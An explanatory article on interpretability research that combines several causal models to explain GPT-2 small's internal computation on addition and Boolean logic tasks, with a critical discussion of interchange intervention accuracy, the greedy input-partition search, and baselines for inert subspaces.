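# Combining causal models when one algorithm explains a neural network only in part: the work of Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger

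## Why does a single algorithm often explain a network only in part?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out which algorithms they run. A network's algorithm comes from training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until it gives the right answers. Anyone with access can read those weights exactly, but the numbers mean little to a person. Researchers therefore write down a candidate algorithm that a person can follow, and test whether the network's internal activity behaves in the same way. Often the candidate matches only in part, correctly predicting the outcomes of some experiments on the network and getting others wrong.

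Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) start from this partial match in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They propose using different algorithms to explain the network's behavior on different inputs. Theodora-Mara Pîslar and Sara Magliacane did the work at the University of Amsterdam, and Atticus Geiger at a research group called Pr(Ai)²R. They presented the paper in May 2025 at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning. Their tools come from a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in full in *Causal Abstraction*.

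### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. For example, an algorithm for adding three numbers X, Y and Z can first compute P = X + Y and then the output O = P + Z. P is an intermediate variable, which means that the algorithm computes it between input and output. A neural network is also a causal model. It has thousands of variables, one for each internal activation, and its weights determine the rules. A small causal model used as a hypothesis about the network's algorithm is called a high-level model, and the network itself is called the low-level model.

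Putting both in the same form lets a researcher intervene on both. To intervene is to override the rule for a variable and hold that variable at a chosen value while everything downstream runs as usual. Causal abstraction is the theory of when two models respond to interventions in matching ways. It needs an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network's internal activity, and from the alignment follows a translation τ that turns a state of the network into a state of the high-level model. The high-level model H is an exact abstraction of the network N if, for every input b and every intervention i under study,

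$$\tau\big(N_i(b)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}(b)$$

where ω(i) is the high-level intervention that corresponds to i. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues built a case by hand in which one algorithm explains a network without exception. Given two pairs of shapes, the network must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches. They chose the weights of a small network so that four neurons in its first hidden layer carry one of these truth values and the next four carry the other. They then used a program to check that every intervention in the test had the result the algorithm predicts. When a network learns its weights from data, nothing guarantees that it will match an algorithm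 this closely.

### One swap, seven hypotheses

The theory does not specify which interventions to test. Researchers in this line of work use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input but overwrite part of its activity with the values that part takes on a second input, the source. They then make the corresponding swap in the high-level model and compare its output with the network's. The advantage of copying values from a real input is that the high-level model determines what they should mean, whereas arbitrary values may correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

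Suppose the base input is (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the source input is (3, 9, 5). The output after the swap depends on what the copied part of the network holds.

| The copied part holds | Value on the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 14 | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X + Z | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 | 17 |
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
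| Z | 5 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |

The seven predictions differ from one another and from 14, so this swap alone distinguishes all seven hypotheses. Other pairs of inputs are less useful. For instance, if the base and source have the same Z, "X + Y" and "X + Y + Z" predict the same output.

### Finding the variable and scoring the match

Copying X + Y requires knowing which part of the network's activity carries it. That part is seldom a single neuron, because a quantity is often spread over many neurons that also contribute to other quantities. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a linear subspace, a set of directions in the space of all activity at a layer.

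Write the activity at that layer as a vector h of n numbers. DAS learns a matrix R with n rows and k columns, where the columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. These columns mark out k directions. A swap replaces the component of h that lies along them and leaves the rest of h as it was:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

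To find R, the procedure performs many such swaps and adjusts R step by step to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and those the high-level model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. Each hypothesis gets its own search and its own R, so it has a good chance to succeed. A low score is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, at least if a linear subspace of size k could have encoded the variable.

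The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a test set D of base–source pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\text{swap}(b,s)} = H_{\text{swap}(b,s)}\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. Pîslar and colleagues use IIA as their measure of faithfulness, that is, of how well a hypothesis matches the network's internal computation. A wrong hypothesis does not score zero. If the subspace really carries the full sum, a hypothesis of "X + Y" still predicts the right output whenever base and source have the same Z, which happens for one pair in ten when the numbers run from 1 to 10 and the pairs are random.

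### GPT-2 small adds three numbers

The first experiment in the 2025 paper applies these tools to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further on one narrow task) with prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", where each number is from 1 to 10. They used a version that picks an answer from a fixed set of classes instead of writing text. After 50 passes through 2,560 training examples, it solved the task perfectly. But there are only 1,000 different sums, and a lookup table would also score 100 percent, so the correct answers are not evidence for any particular method of adding.

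Each of the seven hypotheses in the table above became a high-level model with a single intermediate variable P. In three of the models, no addition has happened yet, and P equals X, Y or Z. In another three, the network has added two of the numbers and still holds the third separately. In the last, P is the complete sum. For each model, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ran DAS on the whole residual stream, the running record of activity to which each layer adds its output. They searched at each of the 12 layers for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, using 256,000 training examples per search. With six tokens in the prompt and 768 numbers per token, the residual stream has 4,608 dimensions at each layer, so the largest subspace covers one eighteenth of them. Results were stable across the three subspace sizes.

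Up through layer 4, X, Y and Z each have their own subspace, and an experimenter can swap any one of them without disturbing the other two. At layer 11, DAS finds no adequate subspace for a single number or for a pair, and only the model of the full sum still works. The change is gradual across the layers in between, with no clean step from "nothing added" to "two numbers added" to "all three added". In those layers, the models other than the full sum get partial scores, with X + Y the best of the three pairwise sums and Z the best of the three single numbers. These two results are consistent, since a network that has combined X and Y but not yet used Z should pass both tests.

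In the early layers, a high IIA for X + Y does not by itself show that the network has added the two numbers. IIA compares only outputs, and a swap that carries over X and Y as separate values changes the output in exactly the same way as a swap that carries over their sum. Swapping X alone gives better evidence, because once that stops working, X has probably merged with something else.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger suggest that X + Y leads the other pairs because GPT-2 uses causal attention, which lets the processing at each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. At Y, the network has access to X but not to Z, so it can already compute X + Y. It can compute Y + Z or X + Z only once it reaches Z, when all three numbers are available and it could just as well compute the whole sum. They consider this explanation likely but do not test it separately.

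The model of the full sum scores perfectly at every layer, including the first ones, where the network has not yet added anything. In this model P is already the answer, so every swap should produce the source's answer. Copying a layer's entire activity from source to base would guarantee that result in any network, whatever algorithm it runs. The actual finding is a little stronger, because a subspace of 256 dimensions is enough, but it concerns how compactly the network carries the information that determines the answer, not how the network computes it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this the trivial model. Geiger and colleagues note more generally that a causal model with inputs wired straight to outputs can represent any input–output behavior.

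The only hypothesis that is always accurate has no content, and every other hypothesis is only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers. That would produce partial scores, though averages like these can have other causes.

### What does a score of 70 percent mean?

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right if 70 percent of the swaps for an alignment succeed, or whether the high-level model could be completely misleading about what happens inside the network.

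You can't tell from the IIA score alone whether a hypothesis fails on particular inputs or at random. Suppose the hypothesis is exactly right for one group of inputs, and a swap succeeds only if base and source both belong to that group. If the group makes up a share p of all inputs, IIA equals p², so a score of 70 percent means that the hypothesis holds for about 84 percent of inputs. A researcher then has a good explanation with a definite list of exceptions. Now suppose the score is still 70 percent, but the failures fall at random over all pairs. Among 1,000 inputs, the largest group whose members can all be swapped with one another without failure would have about fifteen members, so there is hardly any set of inputs on which the explanation is dependable.

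The inputs on which an explanation fails also affect what people can use it for. Geiger and colleagues argue that faithfulness should come in degrees and that the right measure depends on the use. Safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input, while a looser one will do for others. An average over all inputs doesn't show whether the interpretation is faithful on the inputs where safety requires it.

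### The earlier answer: look for inputs where the match is perfect

Geiger had encountered this problem in earlier work with Richardson and Potts, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They studied how BERT, a language model from Google, judges whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 2,678 examples in which the two sentences differ by a single word, with one word more general than the other, such as "plants" and "flowers". If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but negation reverses the inference, so if they are *not* holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Negation of this kind appears in 1,202 of the examples.

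A two-step algorithm solves the task. It first computes the relation between the two words, which is the intermediate variable, and then reverses that relation if "not" is present. After ordinary training, BERT got only 2.2 percent of the negated examples right, which suggests that it ignored the "not". After fine-tuning on negated examples, it got 90 percent right on negated examples whose words had not appeared under negation during fine-tuning. The researchers regarded this as weak evidence that BERT used the algorithm, because a correct answer does not show how a model arrived at it.

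They first tried probes, small classifiers that read a quantity off the network's activity. The probes could read the word relation at 34 of 36 internal locations. This was of little help, because a network can contain information that plays no part in its output. So they turned to interchange interventions, which no earlier study in this line had used. DAS did not exist yet, and each swap replaced the complete vector at one location. They tried a random sample of swaps at all 36 locations to find the most promising one, which was the third-layer vector of the substituted word in the second sentence. They then ran a swap at that location for every pair of examples, about 7 million in total.

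Geiger and colleagues used a greedy search to look for groups of examples within which *every* swap gave the output that the algorithm predicts, rather than reporting an average over these 7 million swaps. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In each group, many of the swaps changed the model's answer, so the agreement did not come from swaps that had no effect. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would have been below 10⁻⁸. The largest group involved only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, which the researchers took as a sign of a coherent area of meaning.

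This is strong evidence that the match is real where it occurs. But the largest group covers less than 4 percent of the examples, and all four together cover at most 9 percent, which is why the researchers wrote that BERT "at least partially" embeds the algorithm. They did not conclude that the algorithm fails on the rest, because they had examined only one location exhaustively, swapping a whole vector may be too coarse, and a greedy search can miss larger groups (an exhaustive search is probably infeasible on any computer). They also raised the possibility that BERT stores the word relation in different places depending on the input, an idea that anticipates the 2025 paper.

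A 2021 follow-up used a much more complex inference task, generated from a tree-structured logical model with many intermediate steps. A BERT-based network implemented parts of that structure, while a simpler baseline network showed none of it. Pîslar and colleagues say both early studies tried to get around partial scores by finding the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction holds perfectly.

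Pîslar and colleagues consider that test too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. The test also gets harder to pass as the group grows, since the number of swaps is the square of the number of inputs. A group of 98 examples has to pass 9,604 swaps, counting those of an example with itself, and the 1,000 sums in the addition task would have to pass a million. A hypothesis that was right on 99.9 percent of that million would still fail about a thousand times. If the failures fell at random, the largest group without any would contain only about 600 of the 1,000 inputs, so a nearly flawless hypothesis would appear to leave two fifths of the task unexplained. They keep the older idea of limiting a hypothesis to the inputs where it works, but they let the researcher choose how accurate it has to be there, and they try other high-level models on the remaining inputs.

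## How are several causal models combined into one?

Pîslar and colleagues combine causal models by dividing the inputs among them. They start with k high-level models M¹, …, Mᵏ that have the same input and output variables but different intermediate variables. They split the set of possible inputs into k cells Δ₁, …, Δₖ, with each input in exactly one cell. On an input from Δⱼ, the combined model M* computes its output the way Mʲ does.

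The combined model contains the intermediate variables of all k models. Suppose that P is an intermediate variable of Mʲ, with a rule F for computing it there. In the combined model, the rule for P becomes

$$F^{*}_P(v)=\begin{cases}F^{\,j}_P(v_j) & \text{if } x\in\Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where v is a setting of all the variables in M*, x is the input in that setting, and v_j is the part of the setting that Mʲ uses. The symbol ∅ is a null value, which marks a variable as inactive. For any given input, the variables of one model have ordinary values and those of all the others are null. The output rule switches between models in the same way.

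Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger illustrate the definition with three models of the addition task and a division by the size of X.

| Cell | Values of X | Inputs | Active variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | 1 to 3 | 300 | P₁ = X + Y | P₁ + Z |
| Δ₂ | 4 to 6 | 300 | P₂ = Y + Z | X + P₂ |
| Δ₃ | 7 to 10 | 400 | P₃ = X + Y + Z | P₃ |

For the input (2, 5, 4), P₁ is 7, the other two variables are null, and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. For (5, 3, 4), P₂ is 7 and the output is 5 + 7 = 12. For (8, 3, 2), P₃ is 13, which is also the output. The combined model and each of the three models in it give the right sum for every input, and they differ only in what they predict after a swap.

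This division is a made-up example that Pîslar and colleagues use to explain the definition. They do not report that GPT-2 small adds small and large numbers in different ways.

The example suggests that a network has several strategies for adding and uses one or another depending on X. But Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger say they combine models because there are no sharp steps between layers. At a given layer, the network may be further along with some inputs than with others. An input in the cell for "Z" would then be one for which the network has not yet used Z, and a few layers later the same input might belong with the trivial model. The definition fits both readings, since it only records which model goes with which input at one layer. A researcher would have to follow the same inputs through several layers to tell which reading is right.

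### Strength and its trade-off with faithfulness

One of the models in a combination is the trivial model. Strength is the share of inputs assigned to any other model:

$$\text{strength} = 1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

In the example above, the trivial model gets 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so the strength is 0.6.

If a researcher assigns every input to the trivial model, faithfulness is perfect but strength is 0. If every input goes to "X + Y", strength is 1 and faithfulness is that model's IIA over all inputs. A combined model can lie anywhere between these extremes. The researcher sets a minimum accuracy, the threshold λ, and looks for the division of inputs that gives the most strength while each non-trivial model reaches λ in its own cell. A combination is worth having if it explains more inputs than each of its component models does at the same accuracy.

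Each input adds the same amount to strength whichever non-trivial model it is assigned to. At an early layer, where X still has its own subspace, a researcher could therefore assign all 1,000 inputs to the model of X alone and get a strength of 1 with high faithfulness. The hypothesis would be true, but it would mean only that the network had not yet added X to anything.

### From swaps to a graph

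To find a good division, Pîslar and colleagues first measure how well each high-level model does on every pair of inputs. They reuse the subspace that DAS found earlier for each model. DAS found these subspaces using examples from the whole range of inputs, not just from the cell that the model ends up with.

They record the results for each model in an evaluation graph, whose nodes are the inputs. Any two inputs allow two swaps, because either can be the base. The edge between them has weight 1 if both swaps give the predicted output, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For example, with the model "X + Y" and the inputs (4, 2, 8) and (3, 9, 5), the predicted output is again 20 when (4, 2, 8) is the base, and 6 + 5 = 11 when (3, 9, 5) is the base. If the network outputs 20 and 12, the edge has weight 0.5. A graph of 1,000 inputs requires 999,000 swaps, so the six non-trivial models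 of the addition task require about 6 million at a single layer.

The IIA of a model on a set of inputs S is the average edge weight within S:

$$\text{IIA}(S)=\frac{2}{|S|\,(|S|-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} w(i,j)$$

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a similar graph in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Its nodes were 1,000 language inference examples, and two nodes shared an edge only if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions. The largest set of inputs with a perfect match was therefore the largest clique, a set of nodes that all have edges to one another. The 2025 version gives half credit for swaps that succeed in only one direction.

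Geiger and colleagues also required a clique to contain at least one "impactful" pair, where the algorithm predicts that the swap changes the answer. Without this requirement, a clique could pass even if the swaps had no effect on the network. Pîslar and colleagues do not state such a requirement. This matters little for "X + Y" in the addition task, because only 6.7 percent of random pairs have the same X + Y and should therefore leave the answer unchanged. In a task with only two possible answers, a much larger share of swaps should leave it unchanged.

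### The search for cells

The algorithm takes the evaluation graphs and a threshold λ, and builds the cells one at a time.

1. For each non-trivial model, sort the unassigned inputs by degree, the number of edges an input has in that model's graph. Inputs with many successful swaps come first.
2. Go down the list and add inputs to a group, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Compare the groups of the different models. The model with the largest group gets those inputs as its cell.
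4. Remove these inputs and repeat with the rest, until no inputs are left or no model can reach λ on any that remain. The trivial model gets the leftovers.

The paper's main text describes step 2 backwards. It describes adding inputs until the next one would give an IIA that "exceeds" λ, but the pseudocode in the appendix keeps an input if the IIA is at least λ, which is the only version that makes sense.

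The appendix also works through a small case in which X, Y and Z can each be only 1 or 2, which gives 8 inputs and 28 pairs of inputs. There are two candidate models, Mⁱ and Mʲ, and the threshold λ is 0.4. The edge weights in the graph of Mʲ add up to 8, so its IIA over all inputs is 8/28, or about 0.29, which is below the threshold. Ordered by degree, the inputs are 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8, 6. The search keeps inputs 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2. Their 10 pairs have an IIA of 0.45, so these five inputs become the cell for Mʲ.

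Inputs 3, 8 and 6 remain. They have no edges to one another in the graph of Mⁱ, so Mⁱ cannot explain any of them to the required standard, and all three go to the trivial model. The combined model covers 5 of the 8 inputs, a strength of 62.5 percent, with no contribution from Mⁱ. The low threshold also makes this example only an illustration, because an IIA of 0.45 means that 11 of the 20 swaps among the five inputs fail.

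The worked case differs from the main text in two ways. First, its search skips input 3 and goes on to accept input 2, which comes later in the order. The search in the main text stops at the first input that does not fit, which would have left Mʲ with four inputs and a strength of 50 percent. Second, the worked case begins with the model whose whole graph has the higher IIA, while the search in the main text and the pseudocode chooses the model that can cover the most inputs. These differences can change the reported strength, so anyone repeating the work would need to know which version produced the published figures.

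### How good is the search?

Pîslar and colleagues call the search greedy, meaning that it takes the option that looks best at each step and never revisits earlier choices. In their conclusion, they suggest that better objectives for dividing the inputs could improve the method.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cohesive Group Discovery in Interaction Graphs under Explicit Density Constraints*, study the same kind of problem for recommender systems, that of finding the largest group of nodes whose edge density reaches a given threshold. This problem is NP-hard for any fixed threshold, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, and in practice exact solvers work only on small graphs. Zhang and colleagues note that greedy methods are fast but tend to get stuck in poor solutions. Their graphs have no half-weights, so they are a special case of evaluation graphs,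 and finding the largest possible cell for even one model is at least as hard as their problem.

Sorting by degree can make the search miss a larger group, as in this example with ten inputs and λ = 1. One input has successful swaps with five others, but those five have none with one another. The remaining four inputs form a clique. The search begins with the first input because it has the highest degree, rejects all four members of the clique, and then accepts one of the five. It ends with a group of two, although the clique would have given a group of four.

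Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) search more thoroughly in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a later paper that Geiger co-wrote. They start from each of the ten inputs with the highest degree, add at each step the input that leaves the group densest, and keep the largest of the ten resulting groups. This would find the group of four. The method is still a heuristic, as Li and colleagues say, and may not find the largest group. A greedy search therefore gives a lower bound on the strength that the same models and alignments could achieve at that λ.

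Zhang and colleagues point out that when λ is below 1, part of a sufficiently dense group may not be dense enough itself. For example, suppose one of three inputs has successful swaps with both of the others, but those two have none with each other. The group has an IIA of 2/3. If the well-connected input has already been assigned to another model, the remaining two have an IIA of 0, and neither can be assigned to this model. The order in which cells are assigned to models can therefore affect how much the models cover in total.

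A cell's average is also a poor guide to any single input in it. With λ = 0.9, a cell of 300 inputs can include 15 for which every swap with another member fails. The IIA is then still 0.902, and the 15 inputs count toward strength like the others. The search tends to include such inputs because it keeps adding inputs as long as the average meets the threshold. Li and colleagues reduce the problem by using a threshold of 0.98 throughout and counting a pair as successful only if both swaps succeed.

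### Swaps between cells

A more serious problem is that the score covers only pairs of inputs in the same cell. In the illustration with 300, 300 and 400 inputs, this is 34 percent of all ordered pairs (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34). Nearly half of the scored pairs lie in the trivial model's cell, where success is expected, so only 18 percent of all pairs test "X + Y" or "Y + Z". Leaving out swaps between cells reduces the number of interventions that have to succeed.

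Scoring those swaps would first require deciding what they mean. Take (2, 5, 4) as the base and (8, 3, 2) as the source. The base is in the cell for "X + Y", but the variable P₁ is null on the source. An experimenter can still carry out the swap in the network, because the subspace that DAS found for X + Y contains some activity whatever the input is. The combined model, however, has no clear prediction, because the definition does not settle how to handle the null value. If the model copies the null value, the output rule has to add ∅ and 4. If the original "X + Y" model supplies the missing value, 8 + 3 = 11, the prediction is 15, but that assumes the network computes X + Y for an input where the combined model has this variable switched off. If the source's active variable P₃ is copied instead, the prediction stays at 11, because the output rule for the base does not use P₃.

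The alignments add to the difficulty because the subspaces for P₁, P₂ and P₃ can overlap. Pîslar and colleagues find each subspace in a separate search, whereas the kind of abstraction that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 gives each high-level variable its own separate part of the network. Any overlap has no effect on the score as long as every swap involves just one model. But this means that only the smaller models have passed a test, each on its own inputs, and the combined model has not passed one as a single model of the network.

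Results from Li and colleagues show that accuracy inside groups can be misleading. They looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that represents the language spoken in a city. About 98 percent of swaps succeeded within each of two groups, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed, and only about 10 percent of all pairs were connected in the graph. Li and colleagues concluded that the subspace separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general. Even a subspace with no influence on the answer would pass when base and source are both English-speaking cities, because the answer should be English before and after the swap. A purely English group would therefore not meet the 2021 requirement of at least one impactful pair.

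Li and colleagues could measure swaps between groups because they tested one hypothesis on all the inputs, so its variable had a value for every input. When each cell has a different model, a model's variable no longer has a value for every input.

### Which inputs belong to which model?

The algorithm returns each cell as a list of inputs. In the illustration, the cells follow a rule a person can state (X is at most 3, and so on), but the search does not favor cells with a simple description, so a list of 300 sums may have no common feature. For the addition task, each list is complete because the graph contains all 1,000 possible inputs. For ordinary language, no list is complete, so a researcher could assign a new sentence to a cell only by running more swaps or by finding a rule that predicts membership, for instance with a classifier like those Li and colleagues train.

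A list also leaves out how the network comes to treat the inputs differently. The combined model switches between rules according to whether x lies in Δⱼ, but no variable represents this switch and no part of the network is aligned with it, so the experiments do not test whether the network contains anything like it. A researcher who thinks the network uses separate strategies could add a variable for the choice of strategy, look for a subspace that carries it, and check whether swapping the values in that subspace makes the network add in a different order. If the cells only reflect how far the network has got with each input, there may be no switch to find, and the open question is why some inputs take more layers than others.

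### More models, more coverage

Strength includes no penalty for the number of models. Adding a model can't reduce the best possible strength, since the new model can always get an empty cell. With enough models, a combination could cover most inputs in small cells, but a smaller share of swaps would be checked, because with k cells of equal size only about 1/k of all pairs fall within a cell. Li and colleagues fix a maximum number of groups in advance and put everything else into a leftover group, although they do this for a single hypothesis rather than a combination of different ones.

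Combining models can also increase strength when the models are wrong about the network. Suppose that a late layer holds only the complete sum, and that the searches for "X + Y", "Y + Z" and "X + Z" all find a subspace that carries it. "Y + Z" then correctly predicts the result of every swap between inputs with the same X, so the 100 inputs with X = 1, for example, form a group with an IIA of 1. At λ = 1, the algorithm assigns them to "Y + Z". It can then assign 90 of the remaining inputs that share a value of Y to "X + Z", and another 81 that share a value of Z to "X + Y". The combined model has perfect faithfulness and a strength of 0.271, nearly three times the 0.1 that each model reaches alone, although the network no longer represents any of the three pairwise sums separately.

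Swaps inside these cells cannot expose the error, because when X is fixed, Y + Z and the complete sum differ only by a constant, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions. The error would show up in swaps between inputs with different values of X, and each model's IIA over all 1,000 inputs would be only about 0.1. A gain in strength from combining models is more convincing if each model also does well on its own over the whole set of inputs, and if the cells are much larger than the groups that a wrong model could get in this way.

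## What did the experiments on GPT-2 small show?

Pîslar and colleagues tested combined models on two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 small, one that adds three numbers and one that works out the truth value of short logical expressions. On both tasks, combined models explained more inputs at high accuracy than single models. The search makes some gain likely, because it starts with the largest group of inputs it can find for any single model and then adds to it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the size of the gain and on whether it would also appear if the network did not compute the variables in the models.

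### Addition

For addition, they examined layer 7, one of the middle layers, where every model except the trivial one had only partial scores. They ran the search on all 1,000 inputs at thresholds λ = 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, with single models and with combinations. They discuss four pairs, each combining a model of a single number with a model of a sum: X with X + Y, Y with X + Y, Z with Y + Z, and Z with X + Z. At the high thresholds, each pair explained more inputs than either model alone, and the combination of all the models explained the most. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no percentages in the text.

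The curves for single and combined models meet at λ = 0.8, probably because a single model already reaches that accuracy on nearly all the inputs, which leaves little for a second model to explain. Whether the addition task needs several models therefore depends on how many failed swaps a researcher will tolerate.

The pairs fit the idea that, at layer 7, the network is at different points in the sum for different inputs. But the scores do not establish this, because a subspace that still holds two numbers separately also passes the test for their sum.

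Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this in the paper that introduced DAS, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They trained networks to compare two pairs of objects, the same task as in the network with hand-chosen weights. In the first layer they found a subspace for whether the left pair matches, with an IIA between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the sizes of the subspace and the network. They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the first object. This second search scored 0.50 or 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give, which suggests that the subspace held the result of the comparison and not the objects themselves. Pîslar and colleagues do not report a second search of this kind.

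### Boolean logic

In the second task, every prompt has the form

$$OP_1\big(OP_2(X)\; B\; OP_3(Y)\big) =$$

X and Y are truth values, and B is either ∧ (and) or ∨ (or). Each OP is either ¬ (not), which reverses a truth value, or an identity operator, which leaves it unchanged. With six choices of two options each, there are 64 expressions. The fine-tuned network gets all of them right. As with addition, we can infer little about its method from this, because the training set was large enough to hold about 40 copies of each expression.

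Pîslar and colleagues consider two algorithms. One applies OP₂ to X and OP₃ to Y, joins the results with B, and applies OP₁ last. The other uses De Morgan's laws to move OP₁ inside the brackets before joining the two sides, so that ¬(¬X ∧ Y) becomes X ∨ ¬Y. Under these laws, "not (P and Q)" means the same as "(not P) or (not Q)", and "not (P or Q)" means the same as "(not P) and (not Q)". The table shows how both algorithms compute ¬(¬X ∧ Y) when X and Y are both true.

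| Variable | Rule | Algorithm | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X′ | OP₂(X) | inside out | false |
| Y′ | OP₃(Y) | inside out | true |
| Q | X′ B Y′ | inside out | false |
| V | OP₁(X′) | De Morgan | true |
| B′ | OP₁ applied to B | De Morgan | ∨ |
| W | OP₁(Y′) | De Morgan | false |

The algorithm that works from the inside out computes the answer as ¬Q, which is true. The one that uses De Morgan's laws computes it as V ∨ W, which is also true. (In the paper's main text, OP₃ is the operator that moves inward, but the definitions in the appendix correctly use OP₁.) If OP₁ is the identity operator, as it is in half of the expressions, V equals X′ and W equals Y′, and the two algorithms are identical.

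Each hypothesis is again a model with one intermediate variable. Besides the trivial model, there are twelve models, six for the variables in the table and six for the parts of the expression itself, which the network would hold before computing anything. Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to search for 256-dimensional subspaces at each of the 12 layers. They chose layer 10 for the combinations because the models' scores begin to separate there. For instance, X scores lower than X′.

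At λ = 1, each model alone explained at most half of the 64 expressions. Combining X′ with either X or OP₂ raised this to 48 (75 percent). Combining OP₂ with V raised it to 56 (88 percent), although each explained less than half alone, so the two must work for largely different expressions. If these results are taken at face value, the network at layer 10 has already applied De Morgan's laws to some expressions and still holds OP₂ separately for others. At λ = 0.8, every model and combination explained all 64 expressions.

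### What would a swap with no effect score?

These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because with only two possible answers, even a subspace with no influence on the network passes many swaps. Pîslar and colleagues do not report how many such a subspace would pass. The following calculation is not from their paper, but it relies only on the definition of the task.

Take the model of OP₂ and the expression in the table. If the source has an identity operator in that place, the swap should change X′ from false to true and the answer from true to false. If Y were false, the part in brackets would be false whatever the value of X′, and the same swap should change nothing. Over all pairs of inputs:

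1. In half of the pairs, base and source have the same OP₂, so the answer should stay the same.
2. In the other half, the swap reverses X′. With ∧ this matters only if Y′ is true, and with ∨ only if Y′ is false. That is the case for half of the base inputs.
3. So ½ × ½ = ¼ of the swaps should change the answer.

An inert subspace gives the right output for the remaining three quarters of swaps, so its IIA is about 75 percent, or 74.6 percent if swaps of an input with itself are excluded. These figures are the same for X, X′ and V. For OP₁ and Q, half of the swaps should change the answer, so an inert subspace has an IIA of about 50 percent.

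Such subspaces exist here. The prompt has 15 tokens with 768 numbers each, so the activity at one layer is a point in a space of 11,520 dimensions. The 64 expressions give only 64 points, which differ along at most 63 directions. Swapping activity along any of the other directions changes nothing. DAS can always choose these directions, so a successful search for OP₂ should score at least about 75 percent whatever the network computes.

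An inert subspace also does well at λ = 1. The 32 expressions with ¬ as their OP₂ form a perfect group, because no swap among them should change the answer. No larger group is possible, because if a group contains an expression whose answer depends on OP₂, every other member must have the same OP₂. Only 32 expressions have answers that do not depend on OP₂.

Adding a second inert subspace, for X′, gives another perfect group, made up of the 16 expressions with a true X′ among the 32 still unassigned. Together, the two models explain 48 of the 64 expressions (75 percent). The same limit applies to X with X′ and to OP₂ with V.

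| Models at λ = 1 | Most that inert subspaces can explain | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| X, X′, OP₂ or V alone | 50% | 50% or less |
| X with X′, or OP₂ with X′ | 75% | 75% |
| OP₂ with V | 75% | 88% |

The calculation assigns one cell to each model. The pseudocode would allow a model to use a second cell, and an inert subspace for OP₂ could then explain all 64 expressions alone. The low coverage of the single models suggests that the published figures use one cell per model.

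The learned subspaces did have some effect, however. Every model explained all 64 expressions at λ = 0.8, so each must have had an IIA of at least 0.8 over the whole task, which is more than an inert subspace can reach for any of these variables. The margin could still be small. For X, X′, OP₂ or V, a subspace that passes every swap that should leave the answer unchanged needs to pass only about a fifth of the swaps that should change it to score 0.8. The group it explains perfectly at λ = 1 could also be made up of expressions that share a value, in which case no swap within the group tests whether the subspace has any effect.

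Two inert subspaces could not reach the 88 percent for OP₂ and V, but some other pairs of wrong alignments could. For example, the subspace for V might actually carry the network's finished answer. In 32 expressions, Y′ is true with ∧ or false with ∨, so the answer is the same as V and every swap among these expressions would succeed. In the other 32, the answer does not depend on OP₂, so every swap would succeed with an inert subspace for OP₂. The combination would explain all 64 expressions perfectly, although neither subspace carries the variable assigned to it.

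DAS did not find exactly this pair. As an alignment for V, a subspace that carries the finished answer would have an IIA of 0.625 over the whole task, while V reached 0.8. But the example shows that two uninformative alignments that fail on different inputs can together give high coverage at λ = 1.

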